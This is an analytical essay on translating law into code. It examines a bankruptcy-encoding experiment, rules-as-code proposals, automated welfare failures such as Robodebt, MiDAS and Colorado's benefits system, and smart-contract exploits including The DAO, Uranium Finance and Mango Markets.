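### Why the lawyers did not prevent the errors

The computer scientists tended to think the task was simple, and one suggested shortening the session. They spent a median of about 7 minutes researching the law online, compared with about 31 for the law students. Most looked up individual words and often copied text from law firms' blogs into their programs. One searched for "dependents" and found the definition used in tax law, without realising that bankruptcy law defines the word differently. They left out the tests that courts apply, even when they came across them, because they thought a faithful translation should stick to the words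 of the statute.

The law students found the task difficult and thought about how courts and clients would handle the problem. But they saw the software as a black box, so they had trouble telling whether their partner's code matched their explanation. The mixed teams' tools also mostly gave wrong advice. None of the participants recognised the errors in their own tools, and the computer scientists in particular were overconfident in them.

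These results weaken the assumption that encoding a rule is safe as long as the law is clear. Courts do not disagree about treating debts separately, yet teams got it wrong, because lawyers can agree on what a rule means even when its text does not make that obvious. Their agreement rests partly on the shared practice that Wittgenstein thought every rule depends on, and a programmer who has never worked in that practice has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

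The study has important limits. It had only six mixed teams, the participants were students or recent graduates, and they spent an average of about three hours on the session, including a warm-up exercise. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to hackathons and small charities, and they caution against applying the results to companies that have refined tax software over decades. The experiment also didn't include people who advised the same debtors without software, so we cannot know from it whether the tools were worse than a hurried volunteer at a legal clinic, or worse than no advice at all, which is what many debtors would otherwise get.

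Large organisations make similar mistakes. Escher and colleagues mention a Colorado benefits system that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that isn't in the relevant law. Bigger budgets don't guarantee more care either, since contractors bidding for government work often leave testing out of their proposals to lower the price. The developers of Robodebt, the Australian scheme that charged welfare recipients with false debts, put an efficient, money-saving design ahead of standards that lawyers and officials had presented.

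### The case for writing rules as code

Supporters of "rules as code" draw a different lesson from such failures. They want governments to publish legislation as a program alongside the ordinary text, and ideally to write the program while the law is still a draft. Usually, an agency hires programmers after the legislature has passed a law, and the programmers discover the gaps when it is too late to ask anyone with authority. If somebody had tried to encode the speeding law before the vote, legislators could have decided whether ten seconds of driving contain one offence or seven.

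The evidence supports at least the claim that encoding a rule reveals gaps in it. The speeding experiment exposed a question that police officers had been able to ignore for decades, and the tachograph study did the same for European law. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), which sets out a research agenda for the two fields, argues that formalising a body of law "forces you to understand it in a far deeper way". Burdon (2024) draws a more modest conclusion from work on coding legislation and regulatory guidance. It argues that computational, legal and regulatory readers approach such texts differently, and that coders who deliberately adopt each mindset can see their interpretive choices more clearly.

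This benefit is not automatic. In the bankruptcy experiment, teams encoded a statute line by line, and most came away thinking it was simple. A programmer has to choose whenever the computer needs an instruction, but she may not notice that another choice was possible. The students' speeding programs all ran, and the ambiguity became visible when the researchers compared them. An agency that wants to find the gaps in a draft law would therefore do well to have several people encode it separately and look at where their results differ. This costs more than hiring one team, but much less than correcting thousands of decisions.

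Removing every ambiguity that encoding reveals also has a drawback. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) observes that regulation by code is always more specific and less flexible than the legal provision it implements. If Congress had been forced to define "undue hardship" as a number, such as an income below 15,000 dollars, the program would have been easy to write and check, but it would have excluded a debtor who earns 16,000 dollars and has a severely disabled child. Early encoding at least lets the legislature choose between setting a number and leaving the decision to judges, but it may also push busy drafters towards whatever is easiest to encode.

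When published code conflicts with the statute, the statute normally takes priority, so a taxpayer whose software applies the wrong rate can go to court. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* warns that people could lose some of this protection if the code itself becomes the legal norm. Rules as code does not require giving the code that status. A government can publish a program as its official reading, let courts overrule it, and still get the early warning about ambiguity.

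### Can lawyers check the code?

All these proposals depend on someone who knows the law being able to tell whether the program is right. *Eiger* (2022) describes a programming framework for encoding regulations. Its designers thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to become an expert in both law and software, so they aimed for code that lawyers and accountants could audit even if they could not write it. In a limited user study, outside consultants paired with the designers to encode real regulations, which is some evidence that the method can work with the designers' help.

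Catala is a programming language for legislation, and lawyers and programmers write it in pairs. It lets them state a general rule and then its exceptions, as statutes usually do, so that a lawyer can compare each paragraph of the law with its code. Its designers gave French lawyers a two-hour course and then asked whether they could read the code, understand it, connect it to the law, and certify that it did exactly what the law required. *Catala* (2021) reports that positive answers rose significantly after 15 minutes of questions and discussion.

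Many of the lawyers still declined to certify the code. The designers attributed this to the example, which came from the US tax code and was unfamiliar to lawyers trained in France. They had also planted a bug in the program. Seven lawyers said they could certify it, and two of them found the bug. The designers considered this very encouraging after such a short course. But the other five matter more to a benefits agency, because they were willing to vouch for a program with a mistake in it. More training and a familiar statute would probably improve the result, but the study is too small to show by how much.

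Checking matters even more if a language model writes the code. A model can turn a page of benefit rules into a working program far faster than a lawyer and a programmer can, and it may have more information about how courts read a statute than the computer scientists in the bankruptcy experiment had. But the program runs even if the model's interpretation is wrong, and the model may make choices, such as how to count offences, that nobody notices.

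A translator who is usually right will still usually make at least one mistake when turning a long statute into code. Suppose a benefit scheme requires 40 separate choices, and a translator, human or machine, gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole program is correct is 0.95^40, or about 13%. A quick reviewer who catches two errors in seven raises that to about 23%, while a careful one who catches nine in ten raises it to about 82%. Not every error affects many people, and testing the program on real cases would find some that a reviewer misses.

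## What happened when governments applied encoded rules to everyone?

Australia, Michigan and Colorado each let a program decide who was entitled to benefits or who owed money back, and each program was wrong about a great many people. Judges, auditors and a public inquiry later examined these systems, and their findings let us identify the step at which someone's interpretation of a rule entered the code.

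### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia pays many benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned that fortnight. The Robodebt program, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, was meant to catch people who had underreported their earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program took a recipient's earnings for the whole year from the tax office, spread them evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the average with what the recipient had reported. If the average was higher, the agency invited recipients to prove that they had reported correctly, and demanded money back if they did not.

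Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting that she has no income. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing.

The effect on her benefit depends on the taper, the rate at which the payment shrinks as earnings rise. In this illustration, which does not use the actual Australian rates, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. She received 13 × 600 = A$7,800 and was entitled to all of it. With an assumed income of A$1,000 a fortnight, her benefit falls by 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the debt is A$5,525, or 71% of everything she received.

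She had the same annual income as people who did cheat. Everyone in the following table earned A$26,000 in the year, claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, and reported no income while claiming.

| When the person earned the A$26,000 | Real debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely before the claim | A$0 | A$5,525 |
| Evenly through the year | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |
| Entirely during the claim | A$7,800 | A$5,525 |

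Averaging gives the correct result for the person with steady earnings, but it produces a false debt for the honest person whose earnings vary and understates what the worst offender owes. Steady earnings are a poor assumption for people on benefits, many of whom claim because their work has stopped or is irregular. "Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense", an article in *The Conversation* by an expert who reported to the public inquiry, adds that students fare especially badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

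The program's arithmetic was correct, but officials had wrongly decided that income in a fortnight could mean an equal share of income for the year. Programmers in the speeding experiment made such choices without noticing, whereas lawyers objected to this one before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that the law required the agency to consider what a person actually earned or received each fortnight.

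When the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, put the idea to ministers in February 2015, it passed on the warning that the law would have to change. By 3 March, the version for the Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. The Cabinet approved it as part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Beach (2026), the judge who dealt with the latest settlement, writes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. A tribunal that hears appeals against such decisions repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt, but the agency kept using it.

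Outside scrutiny also failed, at least at first. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It called both officials' conduct corrupt and cleared four other people. The government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful, and the Federal Court found against the scheme late that year, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

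In July 2023, a Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, concluded that averaging did not follow the Social Security Act's calculation method and often gave inaccurate results, and that the demands caused suffering. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some recipients went without food or took their own lives.

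The government settled a class action for A$112 million in 2021. Documents later made public by the Royal Commission supported a more serious claim, that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. Most claimants can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or have their losses assessed individually instead.

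The settlement pays nothing to people who answered a Robodebt letter with their real income details and received a debt calculated from them. Some of these people objected that they had done nothing wrong, but the agency had not based their debts on average income. So the scheme was unlawful because it calculated debts from averages, not because it compared tax records with benefit records. The agency could have used the averages to decide whose payslips to check.

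### MiDAS and the meaning of fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The state was short of money after the recession. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the agency had owed the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010.

MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants reported and what other records showed. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of what happened next. The program sent an online questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. Many people had stopped claiming by then and no longer checked their accounts. If someone did not reply, the program found them guilty of fraud.

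A waitress might report that she left a restaurant on Wednesday, her last shift, while the restaurant reports Friday, the last day it paid her for. Neither date is false, and calling the difference fraud requires showing that she meant to deceive the agency. MiDAS used such mismatches and claimants' silence in place of evidence about their intentions, which amounted to a choice about how to interpret the word "fraud".

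Silence is weak evidence of guilt even if the agency correctly judges everyone who replies. Suppose 1,000 people receive the questionnaire, 300 of them have lied, and 40% of both the liars and the honest people never see it. The program will find that all 300 liars committed fraud, but it will also find that 280 of the 700 honest people did, so 48% of its fraud findings will be false.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Michigan's automated unemployment claims system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that the state reviewed some of them and found 93% wrong. The error rate may be different for the cases the state didn't review. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) also cites a state audit in which only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. This is a less reliable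 measure of the error rate, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. But the auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so many of them could not appeal in time.

In 2015 some of the people falsely accused of fraud sued in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, alleging that the state had denied them due process by seizing their wages and tax refunds without first giving them a fair chance to contest the accusations. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could receive compensation, and the state settled for US$20 million that October. Not everyone falsely accused qualified, since eligibility depended partly on when the state first took their money (Michigan Public, 2022). By 2024 the agency was replacing MiDAS, and its director was still talking to legislators about "those false fraud findings" (WCMU, 2024).

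### Colorado's 900 unwritten rules

In September 2004, Colorado launched its Benefits Management System, which decided claims for food stamps, cash welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. State programmers entered the rules in tables, and a contractor built the software that applied them. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Citron reported that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007.

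One rule denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer who exceeded income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law. Another denied benefits to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". A third violated Colorado law by stopping food stamps for people with past drug problems. Some mistakes favoured claimants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to college students who did not work the required 20 hours a week.

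As far as the record shows, no legislator or senior official wanted to exclude the cancer patients. The mistake was in the table, not the law, and the state took about two years to correct it after a newspaper described the problem. The contractor had not tested whether the encoded rules matched the policy, and Colorado extended the system statewide after a trial of only 20 days in a few counties. In 2005, one family received 71 conflicting Medicaid notices in six months.

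Citron used the case to argue that such programs bypass two kinds of legal protection. When an American agency makes a rule for everyone, it normally has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments. When it decides about one person, it has to give that person its reasons and a chance to challenge them. A programmer who enters an income limit in a table makes a rule for everyone, but people outside the agency can't comment on it because they don't know it exists. The patient receives only a refusal, so she can't tell whether the agency has the wrong figure for her income or is applying a limit that the law does not contain.

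A hearing may not help her find out. American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed partly by comparing its cost with its likely benefit, a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Suppose an expert would charge US$50,000 to examine the program and the patient's treatment costs US$10,000. The examination looks too expensive for her case alone. But if the same rule has excluded 500 women, the examination could save them US$5 million. Citron objects that the test handles this badly because the cost is immediate, while the benefit accumulates over later cases.

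Encoded rules also cost money after the launch, which the earlier comparison of drafting and application costs left out. Colorado, which still uses its system, paid the consulting firm Deloitte at least US$315 million to maintain and update it between 2018 and mid-2025, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025), a brief by an organisation that campaigns to change the system. The system also left work for county staff. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) describes some who had to go through as many as 80 screens for a moderately complex application and copy data by hand from one screen to another.

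### Four different causes

The three episodes, which people often describe as computer errors, had at least four causes, and a remedy for one cause may not address the others.

Robodebt began with a wrong reading of the law. Better programmers would only have carried out the same instruction more efficiently, and ordinary software testing would not have revealed the error, because averaging was in the specification. Preventing it would have taken someone who compared the specification with the statute, as the lawyers did in 2014, and who had the authority to stop the project.

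Colorado's main problem was coding errors, where the program departed from rules that the state itself accepted. These errors are hard to separate from the first cause. A consultant's review in 2005 attributed some of the bad rules to programmers who had misunderstood the policy, and a list of corrections rarely shows whether somebody misread a regulation or mistyped a condition. Either way, a claims officer could have found many of these errors before the launch by testing the program on invented applicants and comparing its results with the correct answers. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a later article on American benefits systems, likewise attributes such rules more often to mistake or inattention than to intent.

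Reversing the burden of proof caused much of the harm in both Australia and Michigan. Normally an agency that claims money has to show that the person owes it. Robodebt instead required recipients to explain the discrepancy, and it went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people had to look for payslips that were five or more years old. A lawyer quoted in LSJ, a law society journal, said the scheme had in effect moved the onus from the agency to recipients. If the agency had kept the burden of proof, the false reading of "fortnight" would have led to many unnecessary enquiries but far fewer false debts.

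The fourth cause was the removal of staff discretion. Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the Royal Commission's overview. An officer who saw that the woman's job had ended in December could have called her employer. In Michigan, the program itself made the fraud findings.

Colorado kept staff to review and finalise the program's decisions, but still made hundreds of thousands of mistakes. Citron attributes this partly to people's tendency to trust a computer's answer, which limits what human review can achieve. But some staff knew the answers were wrong, because they typed in fictitious data to make the program produce the right ones. Officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. The staff still used their judgement, but they had to falsify records to do so, and those records would mislead anyone who later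 relied on them.

### Were these failures of policy?

An official who wants to automate more decisions can reply that people, not computers, were to blame for Robodebt, and the record largely supports this. Ministers wanted savings, officials hid the legal problem, and the agency ignored the tribunal. Services Australia, which now runs the payments, lists a manual version among the scheme's stages, and a clerk who averages incomes with a calculator acts just as unlawfully. Only two of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal directly with automated decisions. Many of the others concern legal advice, Cabinet papers and the treatment of people on benefits. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that later reforms give individuals more protection but do little about the structural causes.

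The same record also shows why automation mattered. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people. Their work would also have cost money, and most of the promised savings were to come from this measure. Automation made it affordable to act on evidence too weak to justify an officer's time. The two recommendations on automation address this by calling for a clear route to review, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a body to audit such systems.

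The defence is weaker for Colorado, where the published policy was lawful and the program changed it. It also does not excuse Michigan, where somebody made the policy choice to count silence as fraud. Once that choice was in the program, nobody had to face a claimant and accuse her of lying.

Human offices also make mistakes, which is another defence of automation, and Citron notes that front-line officials quietly make policy when the written rules are unclear. But Colorado's error rate for food stamp decisions rose from about 2.93% before the new system to 7.42% under the new system in 2005, when the national rate was 5.48%. A before-and-after comparison in one state cannot separate the effect of the bad rules from that of a rushed launch, but it doesn't support the idea that the program was an improvement.

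Human decisions can also lead to expensive overpayments. Michigan's unemployment agency overpaid an estimated US$3.9 billion in pandemic claims, according to WKAR's *Auditor General’s report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021). Its leaders had told the governor's office in April 2020 that they faced a trade-off between paying quickly and avoiding overpayments. The sum is far larger than any in the MiDAS litigation, though wrongly receiving money is very different from being wrongly accused of fraud by the state.

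The office that would otherwise do a program's work is also seldom well staffed. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues describe American agencies that have lacked resources for decades and now turn to AI because they are short of people. A fair comparison would test the office and the program on the same cases and include how many people each wrongly refuses or accuses. None of the three governments seems to have done this before it switched.

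An advantage of encoded errors is that they follow a pattern. Because Robodebt used one method, a court could deal with it once, and the government could search its records for the people who had paid. Finding the victims would have been much harder if hundreds of officers had each overcharged claimants in their own way. But someone still has to act on the pattern. Beach thought it was clear by 2017 at the latest that the scheme was unlawful, yet the government kept collecting the debts for another two and a half years.

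## Does code remove ambiguity from an agreement, and how is what remains exploited?

The benefits programs in Australia, Michigan and Colorado were supposed to apply laws, so judges and auditors could compare what the programs did with what the laws required. The parties to a smart contract can try to rule out that comparison by agreeing that the program is their entire contract. Szabo (1996) defined a smart contract as "a set of promises, specified in digital form", together with the procedures for carrying them out. Later writers made bolder claims. *Transactional Scripts in Contract Stacks* (Cohney and Hoffman, 2020) quotes an article that says code usually contains no ambiguity and "no variant interpretation is possible". If that were true, nobody could misuse a smart contract, because whatever the program did would be what the parties had agreed.

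Smart contracts appeal to people who distrust ordinary contracts. Grimmelmann (2019), in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, lists their fears: that two judges will read the same words differently, that someone will bribe or threaten a judge, and that the loser will hide the money. A program that holds the money and follows fixed instructions seems to address all three. In 2017 Arizona amended its electronic transactions law to accommodate smart contracts, and seven other states copied the text. But Reyes argues in *Emerging Technology's Language Wars* that the new wording prevents the law from covering them.

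### The terms of The DAO

The first big test was The DAO, an investment fund without managers that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Investors paid ether, Ethereum's currency, for tokens that let them vote on which projects to finance. The fund raised more than US$150 million in May 2016, according to Morris (2016). Its website stated that the terms were "set forth in the smart contract code" and that no other document could add obligations or guarantees to those in the code.

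Bitcoin Magazine (2016) pointed out that terms and warnings appeared on the website, in the developers' online code repository, and in the code itself. Ranking these sources required the clause that gave the code priority, and that clause was written in English. Anyone who wanted to treat the code as final therefore had to interpret an ordinary English sentence first.

An investor who wanted to leave could "split" by taking a share of the ether into a new fund. That May, computer scientists published *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO*, which warned that investors who split were open to attack and that the voting system discouraged people from voting against bad proposals. They were mostly worried about investors using the rules against one another. The attack on 17 June also used the split, but it relied on a programming error.

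### One balance, several withdrawals

Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, traced the theft to a recursive call, in which a program starts a task again before the first run has finished. In simplified form, when an investor left, the fund's program looked up the investor's balance, sent that amount, and then set the balance to zero. On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be a program, which runs when the money arrives. The attacker's program responded to each payment by asking to leave again before the fund had set the balance to zero.

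Suppose the fund holds 100 ether and the attacker's share is 10.

| Event | Fund holds | Attacker's recorded balance | Attacker has received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first request | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| First payment | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Second payment, before the first request has finished | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| Third payment, before the second request has finished | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| All three requests finish | 70 | 0 | 30 |

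If the program had set the balance to zero before it paid, the second request could not have withdrawn anything. The error was only in the order of two steps, and programmers already knew about this type of mistake. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) notes that an earlier security audit of Ethereum and a recent blog post had both described it. The DAO's own developers had corrected the same pattern elsewhere in their code. By 14 June they had proposed repairs, but the investors had to approve the repairs before they could take effect.

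The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund. Estimates of the ether's value ranged from about US$50 million to more than US$60 million.

### The letter that called it a feature

The next day, someone claiming to be the attacker published an open letter. The writer said they had studied the code, found a "feature where splitting is rewarded with additional ether", and "rightfully claimed" the money. In the copy posted to the mailing list nettime (2016), the writer also said a law firm had advised them that this was legal. CryptoCoinsNews reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, thought the letter's digital signature looked wrong, so the attacker may not have written it.

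Whoever wrote the letter, its argument follows from The DAO's own terms. The terms gave the code priority, the code made the payments, and every investor could have read it beforehand. But the same code kept a balance for each investor and reduced it to zero on exit. That record would be pointless if an investor could collect the same balance repeatedly, so someone who read only the code could still work out that it was meant to pay each balance once.

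The letter also appealed to what the code's authors intended, saying that the feature existed "to promote decentralization" and to encourage new funds. Somebody who believed that the code settled everything would not have needed to make that claim.

A group of volunteers used the same flaw to move the remaining ether out of The DAO before other thieves could take it, and meant to return it to the investors. The code allowed their withdrawals just as it had allowed the attacker's, so anyone who calls one a rescue and the other a theft has to rely on something other than what the code allowed.

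### The fork

The DAO's rules locked the stolen ether in a new fund for 28 days, giving people time to argue. Some considered the attack unethical but valid, and others wanted to reverse it. In a hurried vote in July, weighted by how much ether each voter held, 87% supported reversal. But the voters held only about 5.5% of all ether, and about a quarter of the votes in favour came from a single address.

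On 20 July most of the people who ran Ethereum installed software that made an exceptional change to the record, moving The DAO's ether to an address from which the investors could reclaim it. Ethereum Classic kept the old record, in which the attacker still has the money. This split is known as a fork.

The low turnout makes the vote weak evidence of consent. The number of people who installed the new software is better evidence, since nobody could force them to. But anyone who kept the old software risked holding a currency that few others would accept.

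### Does a program's meaning also depend on agreement?

Grimmelmann uses the fork to argue that smart contracts hide ambiguity rather than remove it. He begins with a dispute over a shipment of "chicken", which the buyer took to mean young birds fit for frying and the seller took to mean any bird of the species. The meaning of "chicken" depends on how people use the word, and the court found evidence for both sides in dictionaries, trade practice, government standards and market prices.

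A computer running one version of a programming language always gives the same answer to the same instruction, but another version may give a different answer. In Python, "3/2" produces 1 in version 2.7 and 1.5 in version 3.7, because the developers decided to change what the slash does. The official manual and the standard software have authority only because programmers accept them. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification matches anything in the outside world.

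A blockchain depends on the same kind of agreement. In 2017 the people who ran Bitcoin could not agree on how large a block of transactions should be, and it split into two currencies, Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash. Bitcoin kept a limit of roughly one megabyte, while Bitcoin Cash eventually accepted blocks of 32 megabytes. Whether a 32-megabyte block is valid therefore depends on which currency's rules are applied.

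The DAO's terms referred to code at a certain address on "the Ethereum blockchain", a phrase that had one meaning in May 2016 but could have either of two in August. Grimmelmann calls the phrase underspecified and adds that any reference to a blockchain could become ambiguous in the same way. Raffles and his buyers had a similar problem with two ships named Peerless, although both ships already existed when they signed.

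The state of a particular machine is still certain. Everyone agrees how much ether the attacker's address received on Ethereum Classic, and that the investors got their money back on Ethereum. Grimmelmann concedes that a program's meaning on a given system is far more definite than that of most ordinary words, and that writing a program forces people to be clearer about what they want. He says he is claiming only that perfect clarity is impossible even in theory. He writes that programming languages on a blockchain change meaning in "occasional earthquakes" rather than drifting as ordinary words do.

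Earthquakes are rare, and someone deciding whether to use a smart contract could reasonably ignore them, just as people who sign paper contracts ignore the chance that "chicken" will change its meaning next year. The more common problem is that a program's effect can be fixed without anyone knowing what it is. The DAO's code allowed the repeated withdrawal from the day it started, but thousands of investors paid in without knowing this. The code determined what would happen to their money, but it is poor evidence of what they had agreed to.

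Cohney and Hoffman explain why such surprises are likely. Several steps separate a programmer's intention from the running code, and each can add mistakes. Teams save time by combining their own code with code from other people, but they may not understand the code they then depend on. A compiler, the program that translates the result into machine instructions, occasionally introduces errors too. Most programmers face these problems but can usually correct a mistake after release, while the author of a smart contract often cannot.

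### The cost of inflexibility

Even a program without mistakes may be a bad contract, because business partners often benefit from flexible terms. Sklaroff, in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, gives the example of a supplier who delivers poor goods and, to make up for it, lets the customer pay 60 days late. The parties to a written contract can agree to this by phone, but a smart contract sends the payment on the original date unless they included that option at the start or write a new contract. They could include a general right to renegotiate, but they would have to work out in advance how it operates, which only moves the expense to an earlier stage.

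Sklaroff distinguishes this freedom not to enforce a term from the flexibility of vague words such as "commercially reasonable". Like Kaplow's standards, such words take little effort to draft, but they are hard to apply on a blockchain, where many separate computers have to reach the same result from the same data. The computers would need a lot of information about the parties and their trade, and the parties pay for every operation the network performs. Sklaroff concludes in a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) that smart contracts will be impractical "in all but the simplest transactions".

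His best evidence is a contract between two blockchain companies, Ripple and R3. Ripple gave R3 an option to buy 5 billion units of its currency, XRP, at US$0.0085 each. In return, R3 was to help develop Ripple's business and negotiate a longer-term deal. The price then rose to US$0.20, making the option worth about US$958 million. Ripple refused to honour it and accused R3 of failing to negotiate in good faith.

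Some commentators thought R3 should have used a smart contract so that it could collect immediately. But Ripple would hardly have agreed to a program that could hand over a fortune unless the program also defined everything R3 had to do in return. Both companies' businesses depended on blockchains, and R3 publicly promoted smart contracts, yet they chose an ordinary contract with a vague duty in it. Their choice suggests that even people with a stake in the technology saw its limits, although one example cannot show how common such choices are.

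Many developers now write smart contracts so that a person or committee can replace the code later to repair mistakes or change terms. Users then have to trust whoever holds that power, because a person who can replace the code can usually also take the money. Sklaroff's argument still applies to contracts that nobody can alter, which best fit the original promise.

### An arithmetic slip: Uranium Finance

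People call the gaps that attackers exploit both "bugs" and "ambiguities", but these are different problems. A program has a bug if the people who made it and those who relied on it would agree, once they saw what it did, that this was a mistake. An agreement is ambiguous if informed people could still reasonably disagree about what it required. The DAO had a bug in its payments and an ambiguity in its reference to "the Ethereum blockchain".

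In April 2021 someone exploited a clear bug in Uranium Finance, an exchange that ran on smart contracts, and took cryptocurrency worth about US$50 million. The exchange kept pools of two currencies rather than matching buyers with sellers, and anyone could put in one currency and take out the other. The program set the price by multiplying the two amounts in the pool and checking that the product did not fall after a trade.

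Uranium's developers had adapted the code of Uniswap, an established exchange. Such programs avoid fractions by scaling their numbers up, and the developers changed the scale from 1,000 to 10,000 to set the fee more precisely. However, they changed it only for the amounts after the trade, not for the amounts before it. Each side of the comparison multiplies two amounts, so the tenfold mismatch became a hundredfold error, and the program accepted trades that left the pool with a hundredth of the required product.

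If a pool holds 1,000 units of each currency, the product is 1,000,000. Ignoring the fee, a customer who puts in one unit of the first currency should receive about one unit of the second, because 1,001 × 999 is roughly 1,000,000. With the faulty check, the product only had to reach 10,000. Since 1,001 × 10 is 10,010, the same customer could take 990 units and leave ten.

No one could plausibly argue that the parties intended this or that the price was ambiguous. Both halves of the comparison were supposed to use the same scale, and anyone who noticed the mismatch would have recognised it as an error. Reusing other people's code, a practice Cohney and Hoffman describe, made the error easier to make, because the original numbers were correct and only the adaptation was wrong.

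The same paper describes a near miss at Edgeware, a blockchain project that held almost US$300 million of investors' money in 2019. One line of its program checked that a new account held exactly the amount an investor had just sent. If a stranger had paid a little into the account beforehand, the check would have failed and frozen the process permanently. The programmers should have required at least that amount. A professional audit missed the problem, but an outside programmer found it before anyone exploited it. Edgeware's published description had promised investors protection against malicious attacks, so the code and the description conflicted, though neither was unclear by itself.

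### A price taken at face value: Mango Markets

Mango Markets' code worked largely as its developers had planned, which makes the loss there harder to classify. Mango let customers trade and borrow against their holdings, which its program valued at the current market price supplied by an oracle. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts and used them to take both sides of a large bet on the price of MNGO, Mango's own token. He then bought enough MNGO on other exchanges to raise its price many times over.

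Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bet covers 100 million tokens and the price rises from US$0.04 to US$0.54. One account gains US$50 million and the other loses US$50 million, so the trader is no richer. But the program treats each account separately, so the trader can borrow against the first account's gain even though the second cannot pay what it owes. If the trader withdraws the loan and abandons both accounts, the loss falls on the other customers, whose deposits the program has lent out. Eisenberg borrowed more than US$100 million in about half an hour. He publicly called this "a highly profitable trading strategy" and maintained that he had used the system as its developers designed it.

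The oracle correctly reported the price at which people were trading MNGO, but the program treated that price as a measure of what the collateral was worth. The two are nearly the same for a widely traded currency, but when a token has few buyers, the last price is a poor guide to what a lender could get by selling a large amount, especially if the borrower has just caused the rise. A bank officer would probably have asked why the price had multiplied within minutes and refused the loan.

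Mango is a clearer case of ambiguity than Uranium, because "value" can mean the latest price or the amount a lender could recover, and nobody had needed to choose between them before. The code used the latest price. Mango's customers could say they had always understood "value" to mean the recoverable amount, and Eisenberg could answer that they had deposited their money under the code's definition. One could also argue that the definition doesn't matter because deliberately moving the price was dishonest under either meaning. Correcting the code would not settle that objection, which is about his conduct.

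### An unchecked condition: the Peraire-Bueno brothers

In April 2023 Anton and James Peraire-Bueno obtained about US$25 million from automated traders on Ethereum. Their method depended on how Ethereum assembles blocks. Validators, the computers that take turns adding blocks, often get them ready-made from specialist builders. A go-between called a relay first shows the validator only the block's header, a short summary, and keeps the transactions secret. Once the validator commits to the block by signing the header, the relay releases the transactions.

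The secrecy protects traders who use bots to profit from other people's orders. If someone is about to buy a token, a bot can buy it just before, let the order push up the price, and sell just afterwards. The bot's purchase is safe only if its sale follows in the same block.

The brothers ran their own validators. When one of these validators was due to add a block, the brothers sent eight trades as bait, and the bots responded by arranging to buy large quantities of rarely traded tokens. The brothers' validator returned a header with a genuine signature but two fields set to zero. The relay checked the signature and released the block's contents, although the network could not accept a block with that header. The brothers now knew the bots' orders and could publish their own block, in which they sold the bots the tokens and left out the sales that the bots' trades depended on. The bots ended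 up with practically worthless tokens.

The relay had a bug. The relay was meant to keep the transactions secret until the validator was committed to the block, but a header that the network would reject did not commit the validator to anything. The relay's developers changed the software soon afterwards, and nobody needed to debate its purpose.

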